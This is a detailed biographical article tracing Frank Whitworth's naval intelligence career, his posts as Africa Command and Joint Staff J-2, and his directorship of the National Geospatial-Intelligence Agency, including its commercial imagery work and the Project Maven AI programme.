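# Frank Whitworth: career from naval intelligence officer to Director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

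## Education and intelligence posts before admiral rank, 1989 to 2016

Frank D. "Trey" Whitworth III is a retired United States Navy vice admiral who spent nearly all of his service in intelligence. From June 2022 to November 2025 he was the eighth director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses and distributes imagery and mapping intelligence. Satellogic, a company that collects satellite imagery, then announced his appointment as its president in *Frank D. “Trey” Whitworth, Former Director of the NGA, Appointed as President* (2026).

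Naval intelligence officers work out what an adversary has, where it is and what it is likely to do, and they tell a commander in time to act. They are specialists who do not go on to command warships. When the U.S. Navy listed the captains it had picked for admiral in 2016, it put Whitworth under a separate heading for intelligence officers, with the personnel code 1830.

Several of his senior jobs carried the title J-2. Joint staffs, which serve forces from more than one service, number their directorates, and 2 stands for intelligence. "The J-2" can mean either the directorate or the officer who runs it. That officer sets the analysts' priorities, requests satellites, aircraft or intercepts to fill gaps in the intelligence, and answers to the commander for the result.

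### Ranks, and what a third star depends on

A Navy captain is equivalent in rank to an Army colonel. The four grades of flag officer above captain are rear admiral (lower half), with one star; rear admiral, with two; vice admiral, with three; and admiral, with four. On 30 September 2025, the Navy had 109 one-star officers, 69 two-star, 32 three-star and 9 four-star, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026).

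An officer promoted to one- or two-star rank keeps it from one job to the next, but three- and four-star ranks are tied to particular jobs. Under section 601 of title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, the President designates certain posts as "positions of importance and responsibility" and assigns an officer to each. The officer holds the higher rank only with the Senate's consent, and the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* says the appointment "ends on the date of the termination of the assignment". There are exceptions for an officer under orders to another post of the same level, for one in hospital (up to 180 days) and, at the Defense Secretary's discretion, for one awaiting orders (up to 60 days). The full text at FindLaw adds that the officer keeps the lower, permanent grade while holding the higher one. A vice admiral whose job ends with no other three-star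 job to go to will therefore normally drop back to rear admiral or retire.

According to GAO, Congress's audit office, defence officials prepare a nomination package for the President, who signs it and sends it to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The full Senate then votes. Some nominations also go to other committees, such as the intelligence committee. For an officer's first appointment to three stars, section 601 also requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the officer's performance in joint posts, which gives ambitious officers a practical reason to serve on joint staffs.

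Rank and job were closely linked in Whitworth's case. In July 2021 the Defense Department announced his nomination as vice admiral together with his assignment as J-2 of the Joint Staff, the Pentagon staff that serves the Chairman. Naval Intelligence Professionals' *Rear Admiral Frank "Trey" Whitworth Nominated for Third Star* (2021) shows that he was already doing that job as a rear admiral.

### Education and entry into the Navy

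Whitworth graduated from Collegiate, a school in Richmond, Virginia, in 1985 and earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Duke University in 1989. He also has a master's degree in national security studies from Georgetown University and a diploma from the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. His official biography, the U.S. Navy's *Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth*, includes a year for the Duke degree but not for the master's degree or the diploma, and it doesn't cover how he became an officer.

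Whitworth went back to his old school around Veterans Day in 2018. In Collegiate's *A Noble Calling*, he recalled that the Navy had offered him a four-year scholarship to Duke through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students at civilian universities to become officers when they graduate. He did not describe his commissioning, but the dates are consistent with his becoming an officer through ROTC after Duke. BENS's *Vice Admiral Frank D. “Trey” Whitworth, USN (Ret.)*, a later biography from an association of business executives concerned with national security, credits him with more than 36 years of commissioned service by the end of his time at NGA. Counting back 36 years from November 2025 gives 1989.

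Whitworth said he made the Navy a career because his first year as a midshipman gave him a good impression of the service and its people, and "I never looked back." He said his resolve had grown every year since, partly because of his expanding family and the attack of September 2001.

### Putting the posts in order

The Navy's page on Whitworth groups his posts into command, operational and shore-based tours, and dates none of them. Naval Intelligence Professionals, an association for people in his field, reprinted the text in 2021, and *VADM Frank “Trey” Whitworth*, a page from USGIF, the geospatial intelligence industry's main association, has a version from November 2023. The three are so close in wording that they amount to one source. They differ mostly in how they cover his most senior posts. The 2023 version includes the Joint Staff post and the directorship of NGA, while the Navy's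 page, last updated in January 2026, has neither.

Most of the dates for Whitworth's early career have to come from the military operations that the Navy links to some of his posts. Another comes from Tony Cothron, chairman of Naval Intelligence Professionals, who recalled in the association's *Capt. Frank D. Whitworth III, selected for promotion to rear admiral* that he and Whitworth had been shipmates at Sixth Fleet, aboard the LaSalle, in 1998 and 1999.

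| Post | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Indications and warning officer, U.S. Naval Forces Central Command | Early 1991 | Operation Desert Storm, the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, lasted from January to February 1991 |
| Intelligence officer, Fighter Squadron 31 | 1991 | The carrier USS Forrestal's deployment for Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurds in northern Iraq |
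| Special assistant for political-military affairs, U.S. Sixth Fleet | 1998–99 | Cothron's recollection; Operation Allied Force, NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, lasted from March to June 1999 |
| Director of intelligence, special operations task force in Afghanistan (three deployments) | Between October 2001 and December 2014 | The span of Operation Enduring Freedom |
| Commanding officer, Kennedy Irregular Warfare Center | 2009 or later | The Navy set up the center in 2009 |
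| Director of intelligence, Joint Special Operations Command | In post by mid-2016 | Naval Intelligence Professionals |

The first two rows are uncertain. The Navy's list of operational tours seems to run backwards in time from Africa Command and ends with the fighter squadron, which would make the squadron his first operational post. But Provide Comfort began in April 1991, after Desert Storm had ended. Perhaps he joined the squadron first, went to the headquarters in the Gulf for the war and then sailed with Forrestal. Or perhaps "in support of Operation Desert Storm" covers work that continued after the fighting stopped, or the list is not in strict order. The Navy's entry also gives the headquarters its present double title, which includes U.S. Fifth Fleet, although the modern Fifth Fleet dates only from 1995.

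His other posts before 2016 have no firm dates. They include every shore job, the intelligence post at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, a second, more senior tour at Naval Forces Central Command, and two of his three commands.

### Squadrons, watch floors and briefings

A squadron intelligence officer briefs aircrew before a flight on the air defences and forces they may meet, debriefs them afterwards, and reports their observations up the chain of command. It is a common first job at sea for a naval intelligence officer, and it deals with narrow, immediate questions.

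Indications and warning is slower and broader work. An analyst learns what normal activity looks like for a given force, tracks the steps that force would have to take before an attack, and alerts the commander when enough of them appear. As NGA director, Whitworth described warning at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* as establishing "baseline behavior" and then picking out what is anomalous. It is hard to judge when to raise the alarm, because a commander soon stops listening to an officer who reports every unusual movement, but waiting for certainty may make the warning too late to be useful.

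Several of the shore jobs involved similar work. Whitworth was a watch analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence and at the National Military Joint Intelligence Center in the Pentagon. Watch analysts work in shifts, reading reports as they come in and deciding which are urgent. If the list of shore jobs is also in reverse chronological order, he later became the intelligence briefer for the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, and for the Secretary of the Navy, its civilian head. A briefer chooses a few items from many, presents them in minutes and takes questions from people who can act on the answers.

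He also served as senior duty officer in the White House Situation Room, leading a shift at the centre that keeps the President and the National Security Council staff informed around the clock. Jeh Johnson, the former homeland security secretary, called this "perhaps coolest of all" Whitworth's jobs while interviewing him, but they did not discuss what he had done in it.

Two posts differ slightly from the pattern. At Sixth Fleet, which operates in the Mediterranean, he was special assistant for political-military affairs, a job that usually means advising the commander on allied and other governments in the region. Such advice would have mattered a good deal while NATO was at war over Kosovo, but the Navy's entry gives only the job title. He also held a fellowship at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, under a Navy programme that places officers in such institutions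 to study policy.

### Targets

When Johnson asked about the US strike in Kabul in August 2021 that hit the wrong vehicle, Whitworth told the Council, "I've been in the targeting business my entire career," and counted several tours in Afghanistan as part of it. The remark is too broad to describe every post he held, because a Situation Room shift is not targeting and only one entry in the Navy's list includes the word "targets." It fits his special operations posts much better, and they were most of his wartime work.

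Targeting means finding, identifying, locating and prioritising what a force may strike or otherwise act against. At a second Council on Foreign Relations event, *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth described it as a cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and guidance. In the next step, target development, analysts discover possible targets and check that each is valid under that guidance and under the rules of engagement, which state when a force may use its weapons. The laws of armed conflict also apply. Whitworth said Americans grow up understanding necessity, proportionality and humanity, but that distinction, which means telling a combatant from a noncombatant, is harder. When analysts make a "positive identification", they tell the person who will decide on a strike how confident they are in it.

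In that entry the U.S. Navy lists the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and other signals, followed by a comma and the post of "chief of targets" for the region under Central Command, the US military command for the Middle East and parts of Central and South Asia. Given the comma, the natural reading is that this was a single job at the NSA. However, Whitworth returned to the agency in a more senior post in 2018, and that post has no entry of its own, so the agency's name could refer to both periods. The title alone also doesn't show what kind of targets he handled. At a signals agency, a "target" is often a person or network whose communications analysts want to collect, which may have nothing to do with a strike.

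### Intelligence for special operations

Whitworth was director of intelligence at three levels of special operations. He held the post at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, the Navy unit better known as SEAL Team Six, and at a special operations task force in Afghanistan over three deployments. BENS calls the Afghan task force "joint", but the Navy omits the word. His most senior of the three posts was at Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, the headquarters that prepares and directs special operations task forces drawn from several services.

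An intelligence director in such a unit spends much of the time on individuals. A person is harder to find and track than a tank battalion, because he can look like anyone else in a town and may know that someone is searching. At the Council, Johnson asked Whitworth whether NGA could identify a particular man from above. Whitworth would not discuss how sharp the images were, but said that in a search for an individual, especially a terrorist, full-motion video has an advantage over a still image because it shows behaviour. Analysts can follow where someone goes and whom he meets, and compare that with intercepted communications and reports from informants. A raid may produce documents and phones that lead to the next person.

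That is how this kind of work generally goes, not an account of particular missions. Neither the Navy nor BENS links Whitworth to any named raid or strike. Without dates for his time at the Development Group, we cannot match his tour to the unit's famous operations.

Around the time of these posts, he returned to Naval Forces Central Command as its director of intelligence and deputy director of its maritime operations center. The second role is more unusual for an intelligence officer. A fleet staff uses a maritime operations center to plan and direct the daily work of its ships and aircraft, so the deputy helps run operations as well as providing intelligence for them.

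### Three commands

Whitworth held three commands before he became an admiral, all ashore. In each, he had authority over a unit and its people and was responsible for both, whereas a director of intelligence is a staff officer who advises a commander.

Whitworth was in charge of the Kennedy Irregular Warfare Center, a part of the Office of Naval Intelligence in Suitland, Maryland. Irregular warfare means conflict with insurgents, terrorists and other opponents who avoid conventional battle. The center's analysts answered questions from forces overseas, and some deployed with them. Its main customers were Naval Special Warfare, the Navy's SEAL community, and the Navy's expeditionary forces. According to the Office of Naval Intelligence's *Kennedy Irregular Warfare Center*, these customers often called on the center's analysts to serve as directors of intelligence or collection managers, the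 kind of job Whitworth himself did in Afghanistan.

His dates there are uncertain. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *New Commanding Officer Takes Helm of ONI's Kennedy Irregular Warfare Center* (2011) records that Captain Copley took over from Captain Doug Peabody on 15 December 2011 and was the fourth commander since 2009, so Whitworth must have been one of the first two commanders or have come after Copley.

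The Joint Intelligence Center Central was a larger organization, based at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, that served Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In August 2009 the command opened a four-storey building there, called the Joint Intelligence Operations Center, with about 270,000 square feet and room for some 1,300 workers, bringing together intelligence work that had been spread across the base (U.S. Central Command, 2009). At least one other officer held both this command and the Kennedy center. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *Chesbrough Assumes Command of Kennedy Irregular Warfare Center* reports that the outgoing commander, Captain Michael Brookes, was leaving to lead the Central Command center. Whitworth may have moved in the same direction, though one parallel case is weak evidence.

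The third command, the Navy Element of U.S. Central Command, was probably the least substantial. A service element handles administration and discipline for that service's members at a joint headquarters, and an officer can lead it while holding another job there. Whitworth plausibly did so while he ran the intelligence center. BENS mentions only the other two commands.

By the summer of 2016 he was a captain and the J-2 at JSOC. The Congressional Record (2016) for 13 July lists him among the officers for appointment as rear admiral (lower half) under section 624 of title 10, which covers ordinary promotions. His next assignment was as J-2 of U.S. Africa Command in Stuttgart.

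## Intelligence director for Africa Command and the Joint Staff, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, Whitworth succeeded Robert Hoppa as intelligence director (J-2) of U.S. Africa Command, his first post as an admiral, and he stayed until 2018. Naval Intelligence Professionals reported the assignment and his selection for rear admiral (lower half). *Whitworth Nominated for Assignment to U.S. Africa Command*, from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence specialists, confirms the job but shortens his rank to "rear admiral", which is one grade too high.

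### The J-2 of a combatant command

A combatant command directs US forces of all services in one region or function. Africa Command's region covered 53 countries, according to a statement by its commander, General Thomas Waldhauser, to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2017). Waldhauser said the command worked with African partners on "local solutions to radicalization, destabilization, and persistent conflict". For an intelligence director, this means spending much time on what other countries' forces know and need, as well as on the enemy.

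The job was much broader than Whitworth's previous one at JSOC, where intelligence work often meant locating a particular person. Intelligence staff at a regional command might have to judge whether an armed group was gaining ground, whether a government could hold its capital or whether an embassy was in danger. Several of these questions could come up on the same day in countries thousands of miles apart.

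A regional command's J-2 receives intercepts from the NSA, imagery from NGA, reports from human sources, video from drones, and information from defence attachés and partner governments. The staff turns this into daily briefings, warnings, files on possible targets and longer assessments for the command's war plans. The J-2 sets the analysts' priorities, ranks the command's requests for more collection and decides how much confidence to express in a judgement. The commander or someone higher decides whether to strike or move troops. The J-2 does not control the satellites and has to request them, in competition with commands in the Middle East, Europe and the Pacific.

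Sharing intelligence with partners is the most publicly visible part of the work in Stuttgart. *AFRICOM Hosts East Africa Directors of Military Intelligence Conference* (Herring, 2018) describes a two-day meeting that the J-2 directorate held in February 2018 for intelligence chiefs from East Africa, with officials from Europe, Canada and the African Union's mission in Somalia. African partners had told the directorate that they knew too little about how smuggling by sea helped violent extremist groups, so the organisers made trafficking the theme. Island states such as Seychelles and Comoros did little of the fighting on land, but their coast guards could see some of the traffic in weapons, drugs and recruits.

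Somalia's director of military intelligence attended too. African Union troops had begun to leave Somalia the previous November, under a limit set by the UN Security Council, and the delegates discussed what intelligence support Somali forces would need as they took over. The directorate held similar meetings for the countries around Lake Chad and for North and West Africa. Whitworth led the directorate as J-2 at the time, but Herring did not mention him and instead quoted the Army major who organised the conference. Hurd (2019), in *East Africa DMI Conference*, covered the next one and quoted Whitworth's successor, Rear Admiral Heidi Berg, as saying that the point of these meetings was "building trust".

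From August to December 2016, US aircraft bombed Islamic State fighters in the Libyan city of Sirte. Without the date of Whitworth's arrival, it is unclear how much of that campaign he saw as J-2. US strikes in Somalia increased in 2017, and that October militants killed four American soldiers in an ambush in Niger. Whitworth's directorate was responsible for following all of these threats. The Navy's biography and the later one from BENS, the business executives' association, give only his title at Africa Command and mention no particular warning, assessment or error by him concerning Libya, Somalia or Niger.

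Whitworth may have earned France's national defence medal in gold while at Africa Command, since French troops were fighting jihadist groups in the Sahel with American help at the time. The biography that Naval Intelligence Professionals reprinted in 2021 lists the medal but doesn't give a year or a reason for it.

### The National Security Agency post and its titles

On 9 March 2018 the Defense Department announced in *Flag Officer Assignments* that Whitworth would move from Africa Command to Fort Meade, Maryland, as "deputy chief, tailored access operations (S32)" in the NSA's signals intelligence directorate. Seven weeks later the Navy named Berg, then a captain, to replace him in Stuttgart.

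Tailored Access Operations was the part of the NSA that broke into foreign computers and networks. Much signals intelligence comes from intercepting messages as they travel over the air or through cables. In network exploitation, an operator instead finds a weakness in the machine that holds the information, breaks in, installs software to keep access and copies what analysts have asked for. The purpose is to collect intelligence, whereas a cyberattack is meant to disrupt or destroy.

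The work had much in common with Whitworth's earlier jobs because it involved choosing which networks were worth the effort and the risk of discovery. Tim Kosiba had once been technical director of a "Requirements and Targeting Office" inside Tailored Access Operations, according to the National Security Agency's announcement of him as its deputy director.

Later descriptions of Whitworth's post use a different name. BENS calls him "Deputy Director for Computer Network Operations". Sources about other officers who held the job help explain the difference, including Federal News Network's *DoD Cyber Command to get new senior leaders* (2011), Seapower's *Navy Announces New Flag Assignments* (2020) and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's official biography of a Marine general, *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*.

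| Officer | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Kohler, leaving the post in 2011 | Deputy chief of Tailored Access Operations | Federal News Network |
| Frank Whitworth, assigned in March 2018 | Deputy chief, tailored access operations (S32) | U.S. Department of Defense |
| Frank Whitworth, in a biography written after he retired | Deputy Director for Computer Network Operations | BENS |
| Michael Groen, after his time as Joint Staff J-2 | Deputy Chief of Computer Network Operations | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
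| Jeffrey Scheidt, assigned in mid-2020 | Deputy chief, computer network operations | Seapower |

The simplest reading is that the NSA renamed the organisation between March 2018 and 2020 and the post stayed the same. Groen's biography supports this, since it describes Computer Network Operations as a "Computer Network Exploitation organization", which is what Tailored Access Operations was. BENS probably used the newer name for a job that Whitworth began under the older one.

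The best-supported title for Whitworth's appointment is "Deputy chief, Tailored Access Operations", which comes from the official notice issued at the time. The weakest part of BENS's version is "deputy director". Every announcement about the post uses "deputy chief", and the NSA's deputy director is the agency's second-in-command, a position Whitworth never held.

The U.S. Navy biography omits the post, which is harder to explain. It mentions the NSA only in connection with his earlier work as chief of targets for the Central Command region. Secrecy seems an unlikely reason, because the Defense Department had already published the assignment, including the office code. Perhaps nobody updated that part of the text. His biographies give the job's title but don't describe what he did in it.

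### An exchange with Michael Groen

In 2019 Whitworth moved to the Pentagon as J-2 of the Joint Staff. He succeeded Groen, then a major general, whose biography lists him in that job in "2018/2019" and at the NSA immediately afterwards. Nelson (2020) reported in *Maj. Gen. Michael Groen Nominated to Oversee Joint AI Center* that Groen was still at the NSA in September 2020.

Groen took Whitworth's job, under its newer name, and Whitworth took Groen's. The biographies don't give the exact dates or show whether anyone planned the two moves together.

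Whitworth's own move is difficult to date because he changed jobs while the Navy was not issuing notices like the one of March 2018. It stopped announcing admirals' promotions and assignments in October 2018. Harkins (2019), in *CNO: Navy Admirals Are Facing Cyberattacks*, reported that Admiral John Richardson, the Chief of Naval Operations, defended the policy by saying that new admirals were coming under personal cyberattack and that the notices left them exposed. Richardson did not specify how. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps continued to publish their own notices. According to Seapower's *Burke Leads List as Navy Resumes Flag Officer Announcements*, Richardson's successor reportedly reversed the policy after a query from Senator Elizabeth Warren, and the notices resumed in May 2020.

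The Senate confirmed Whitworth's second star on 28 March 2019, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2019). This was an ordinary promotion with no job attached, but the J-2 was then a two-star post, so the timing suits a move that spring or summer. He was certainly in place by the end of September, because he served under General Joseph Dunford, who then handed over the chairmanship to General Mark Milley.

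### How the Joint Staff J-2 works

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the President's principal military adviser and does not command troops. Unlike a J-2 in the field, the Chairman's J-2 therefore mainly serves people who make national decisions or advise on them, often about several regions at once. The combatant commands have their own intelligence staffs.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *J2 Joint Staff Intelligence*, the directorate supports the Chairman, the Secretary of Defense, the rest of the Joint Staff and the "Unified Commands", an older term for the combatant commands. It is the "national level focal point" for crisis intelligence to support military operations, indications and warning within the Defense Department, and the commands' intelligence requirements.

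In a crisis, the work might begin when watch officers in the Pentagon see reports that a foreign army is moving troops towards a border. They would compare the movement with past exercises and ask the regional command's J-2 what his analysts make of it. The Joint Staff J-2 would press the agencies for imagery or intercepts that could settle the open questions, such as whether field hospitals and fuel have moved up with the tanks. He would then tell the Chairman what has changed, how sure the analysts are and where the agencies disagree. The Chairman would take that to the Defense Secretary and the White House, usually within hours, and come back with more questions.

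Whitworth had already worked near both ends of this process. As a junior officer he was a watch analyst at the National Military Joint Intelligence Center in the Pentagon, and in Stuttgart he had been one of the regional directors who send in requests. The Joint Staff J-2 has to weigh these requests against each other because surveillance aircraft are always scarce, and those flying over Somalia can't be used elsewhere at the same time.

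The directorate's longer-term work includes coordinating joint intelligence doctrine, the common methods that let officers from different services work on one staff, and managing the wider intelligence community's support to military operations. It also leads assessments of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military panel that reviews what equipment the forces need. These assessments give the J-2 some influence over the sensors his successors will have, though he does not control the sensor budget.

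The J-2 cannot do all this with a small personal staff and relies on the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses intelligence from every kind of source for the Defense Department. The Pentagon abolished the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate in 1963 and gave its functions to DIA, then restored it as a full directorate in 1991 while keeping it linked to DIA. The directorate has since been part of both the Joint Staff and DIA, and DIA supplies much of its workforce.

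The arrangement lets an officer who works near the Chairman draw on DIA's many analysts, so the Joint Staff does not need to build a rival agency. It also leaves the Chairman with two senior military intelligence advisers, because the director of DIA advises him too. Whitworth's biographies do not cover how he and the directors of DIA divided that role between 2019 and 2022.

### The third star

On 15 July 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that the President had nominated Whitworth for vice admiral and for assignment as J-2 of the Joint Staff, a post he had already held for about two years. The nomination had to name a post because the rank of vice admiral is tied to a particular position.

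The post itself was upgraded to three stars. Groen and the other J-2s of the previous two decades had two. The directors for operations, logistics and plans had been three-star officers since 1964, and by 2021 every other Joint Staff directorate except personnel also had a three-star head. The upgrade gave Whitworth the same rank as the operations director, whose plans his analysts had to inform and sometimes question. The post kept its higher rank after he left. His successor, Dimitri Henry, was a lieutenant general, the Marine equivalent of a vice admiral, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff now list Vice Admiral Thomas Henderschedt in the post.

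On 29 July, two weeks after the announcement, Senator Martin Heinrich asked the Senate for unanimous consent to confirm 20 calendar items together, along with long lists of more junior officers, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2021). Nobody objected, so the Senate confirmed Whitworth's promotion without debate or a recorded vote. It took effect the next day.

### Afghanistan and Ukraine

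Whitworth was the Chairman's intelligence director during the fall of Kabul and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and his directorate's formal duties included warning of such events. Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021, about two weeks after he received his third star. On 29 August a US drone strike there killed ten civilians, and Jeh Johnson later asked him about it at the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia began massing troops near Ukraine that autumn and invaded on 24 February 2022.

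Whitworth almost certainly briefed Milley on both crises, but his published biographies don't describe what he said. They also don't show whether he expected the Afghan government to last longer than it did, whether his directorate had any part in the Kabul strike, or how early he judged that Russia would attack. The US government publicly and correctly warned of the invasion, but that judgement drew on several agencies and can't simply be credited to the J-2. Blaming him for Afghanistan calls for the same caution.

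By the time of the invasion, Whitworth had already been nominated as director of NGA. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Flag Officer Announcement* from January 2022 reports the nomination and his "reappointment to the rank of vice admiral".

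## Appointment and work as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

Whitworth took over NGA on 3 June 2022, four months after the Senate confirmed him. It was by far the largest organisation he had led, and he had to explain his work in public far more often than before.

### What NGA does and whom its director answers to

Whitworth described NGA's work as targeting, warning and safety. At the Defense Writers Group (2024), where journalists question officials on the record, his examples of safety issues included a new obstacle near a runway and a newly discovered mountain on the seabed. In *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*, Whitworth (2025) told a House Armed Services subcommittee that NGA maintained data on more than 49,000 airfields. The agency also maintains the World Geodetic System 1984, the reference frame that GPS uses to determine positions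 on Earth.

The National Reconnaissance Office operates the spy satellites and buys commercial images on NGA's behalf. NGA's staff decide what the satellites should photograph, which they call tasking, and analyse the results. They also buy finished analysis from companies.

Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that the agency had about 16,000 people in November 2024, only about 3 percent of them military. About 9,000 worked in northern Virginia and 3,500 in St. Louis. Another 1,000 to 1,500 worked at military headquarters, typically 80 to 100 at each combatant command. They could help a commander without asking Whitworth's permission.

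The director has two superiors because NGA is both a combat support agency, with a legal duty to support forces in operations, and a member of the intelligence community. It belongs to the Defense Department, which pays its staff, and Whitworth reported to the Defense Secretary through the under secretary for intelligence and security. He also took guidance from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence community. The DNI had delegated to him the role of "functional manager" for geospatial intelligence, which meant setting standards for that work even in organisations he did not run. The agency's origins help explain this arrangement, since Congress created its forerunner in 1996 by merging the Pentagon's mapping agency with the CIA's centre for interpreting photographs and some smaller offices.

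Whitworth reported to both the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the Defense Secretary, who could want different things from the same satellites. When a journalist at the Defense Writers Group asked who would settle a disagreement over tasking priorities, he replied that this was "still being actually worked out". He said the DNI and the Defense Secretary would ultimately decide the tasking of new satellites that track moving vehicles. In the meantime, NGA had opened a Joint Mission Management Center, where Space Force and combatant command staff sat alongside NGA's own tasking staff. The center began work at the end of May 2024. A year later, NGA and the Space Force signed an agreement on the Space Force's programme for tactical surveillance, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*.

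### Nomination and confirmation

President Biden's nomination of Whitworth reached the Senate on 4 or 5 January 2022. Its message number in the Congressional Record's executive calendar is 1609, which falls between number 1603, received on 4 January, and number 1610, received on 5 January.

The Pentagon announced the nomination on 10 January. MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Whitworth as Next NGA Director* gives that as the date of the nomination, but the message numbers show that the Senate had already received it by then.

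On 1 February, Senator Jack Reed reported the nomination favourably for the Armed Services Committee (Congressional Record, *Executive Reports of Committee*, 2022). The Senate confirmed it at 9:07 p.m. the next day (Senate Press Gallery, *Wednesday, February 2, 2022*, 2022). Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked for unanimous consent to approve calendar numbers 695 to 700 together, along with lists of more junior officers, and nobody objected (Congressional Record, 2022). NGA announced the confirmation on 4 February (NGA, 2022).

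None of these records mentions a confirmation hearing, and there probably wasn't one. The committee marked three civilian nominees that day with an asterisk, meaning that it recommended them subject to a commitment to testify when asked. Whitworth and the other officers had no asterisk. The missing asterisk is weak evidence about whether there was a hearing, but it shows that the committee handled him as part of a batch of military promotions. The calendar entry reads "to be Vice Admiral" and doesn't mention NGA. He already held that rank but needed the Senate's consent to keep it in the new job.

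NGA (2022) reported that Ronald Moultrie, the under secretary of defense for intelligence, and Avril Haines, the DNI, presided over the ceremony on 3 June, so both of Whitworth's chains of authority were represented. Whitworth replaced Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, who was retiring after serving as director since February 2019. In ODNI's *DNI Haines Welcomes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth as NGA Director* (2022), Haines said she had worked with Whitworth while he was the Chairman's J-2 and had found him "a leader with integrity and passion".

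### Warning and commercial imagery

"Warning is the big behemoth for us," Whitworth said in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). He became director just over three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and his staff watched closely for signs that the war might turn nuclear. At 8:45 every morning he questioned analysts, some of whom had worked through the night, about what they had seen. The meeting always opened with the same graphic, which showed what they did and did not know about the risk of nuclear escalation.

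NGA also gave Ukraine access to commercial satellite images, which are easier to share than classified ones. Vetted Ukrainians used a web portal, Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, that had more than 400,000 users in all. NGA delivered over 325 million unclassified images in 2024, according to Whitworth's House testimony. He told reporters he had "no idea" whether commercial images had helped Ukraine prepare its incursion into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024.

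In May 2024 a House Armed Services panel raised combatant commands' concerns that commercial imagery was reaching them too slowly. Asked about this at the Defense Writers Group, Whitworth called the criticism "a bit unfair and unfounded". He said that nobody at NGA stood between users and the images, and that once an image was in the portal, users got it at the same moment as NGA. He added that his inbox would be full if the agency were failing the commands.

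His reply covers existing images but not how long a command waits for a new picture of a particular place, which could be where the delays were. He also said in support of his case that a quarter of NGA's staff worked outside the Washington area and St. Louis, most of them with the commands and services. That would be more than 2,000 people, well above the figure of 1,000 to 1,500 he gave the Council three months later. In May 2025 he said the commands had since given NGA "glowing marks" through the under secretary's office, but he didn't publish them.

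Whitworth told the Council that NGA could obtain commercial images of US territory when another agency asked for help in a disaster, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency did after hurricanes. His interviewer, Massimo Calabresi of Time, said this did not sound like much protection against spying on citizens. Whitworth answered that his staff knew their legal limits and that much of the help was printing maps with a common grid so that search teams could coordinate. He said NGA left once the search ended.

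Domestic work also grew in 2025 because of President Trump's executive order on border security, after which Whitworth set up a Border Task Force and sent staff to the border. NGA also made 7,500 new maps covering all of Latin America in about eight weeks. In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth said software could now produce a map in 20 minutes instead of two months, and that the whole set would have taken seven and a half years under the old process. These figures are consistent only if the old process had roughly 170 maps under way at once, so the time saved per map is a poor guide to how many people the work once needed.

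### Project Maven at NGA

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply commercial AI to military data. Its best-known use is computer vision, in which software scans images and marks objects that may matter, such as vehicles or launchers. NGA took over this work on imagery during Whitworth's first year. He said the under secretary chose NGA because it had the most data and therefore the hardest version of the problem. He told the Council that a face fills about 80 percent of an airport camera's picture, whereas NGA might be looking for something that fills about one five-millionth of an image, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise.

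NGA provides what Whitworth called the "engine," which consists of the detection models, the servers and networks, and the systems that pass data between classification levels. Users in the field work mainly with Maven Smart System, an interface whose main contractor is Palantir, with about a dozen subcontractors. It shows possible targets alongside information on available munitions and aircraft, so operations and logistics officers use it too. Calabresi asked whether private companies supplying targeting software had to follow the same government rules on AI. "Absolutely," Whitworth said of the standards he had described, adding that a government official still decided whether each product was acceptable.

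Sources differ on when NGA took over Maven. MeriTalk reported that NGA received operational control in 2022, while according to GovConWire's *NGA Director Frank Whitworth Shares How AI Will Transform GEOINT*, the agency assumed leadership in January 2023. Maven then became a program of record, which means it had its own approved requirement and budget line and no longer counted as an experiment. BENS's later biography of Whitworth credits him with making that conversion "in only 11 months".

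The claim is plausible. Eleven months from January 2023 would end in December 2023, and Whitworth told the Council that the process took "less than a year". By August 2024 he was saying that Maven was a program of record and had also passed a review by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. But the evidence for the end date comes from him and from BENS, and his May 2025 keynote is slightly inconsistent with it. He spoke of progress "in the year since" Maven became a program of record, which taken literally would put the change in spring 2024, though he may have been speaking loosely. Counting from early 2022 would also make the conversion longer than 11 months.

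BENS adds that Maven was the department's first "software pathway" acquisition. This claim is harder to accept because the Pentagon introduced the pathway, a faster route for buying software, in 2020, and other programmes were using it before Maven reached NGA. BENS may mean something narrower, such as that Maven was the first AI programme to become a program of record that way.

In May 2025 Whitworth reported that, by NGA's count, Maven had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January and over four times as many as in March 2024. Users reached it through more than 35 tools belonging to the services and combatant commands. He would not say where commanders used it in real operations, though he named European, Central and Indo-Pacific Commands among its users.

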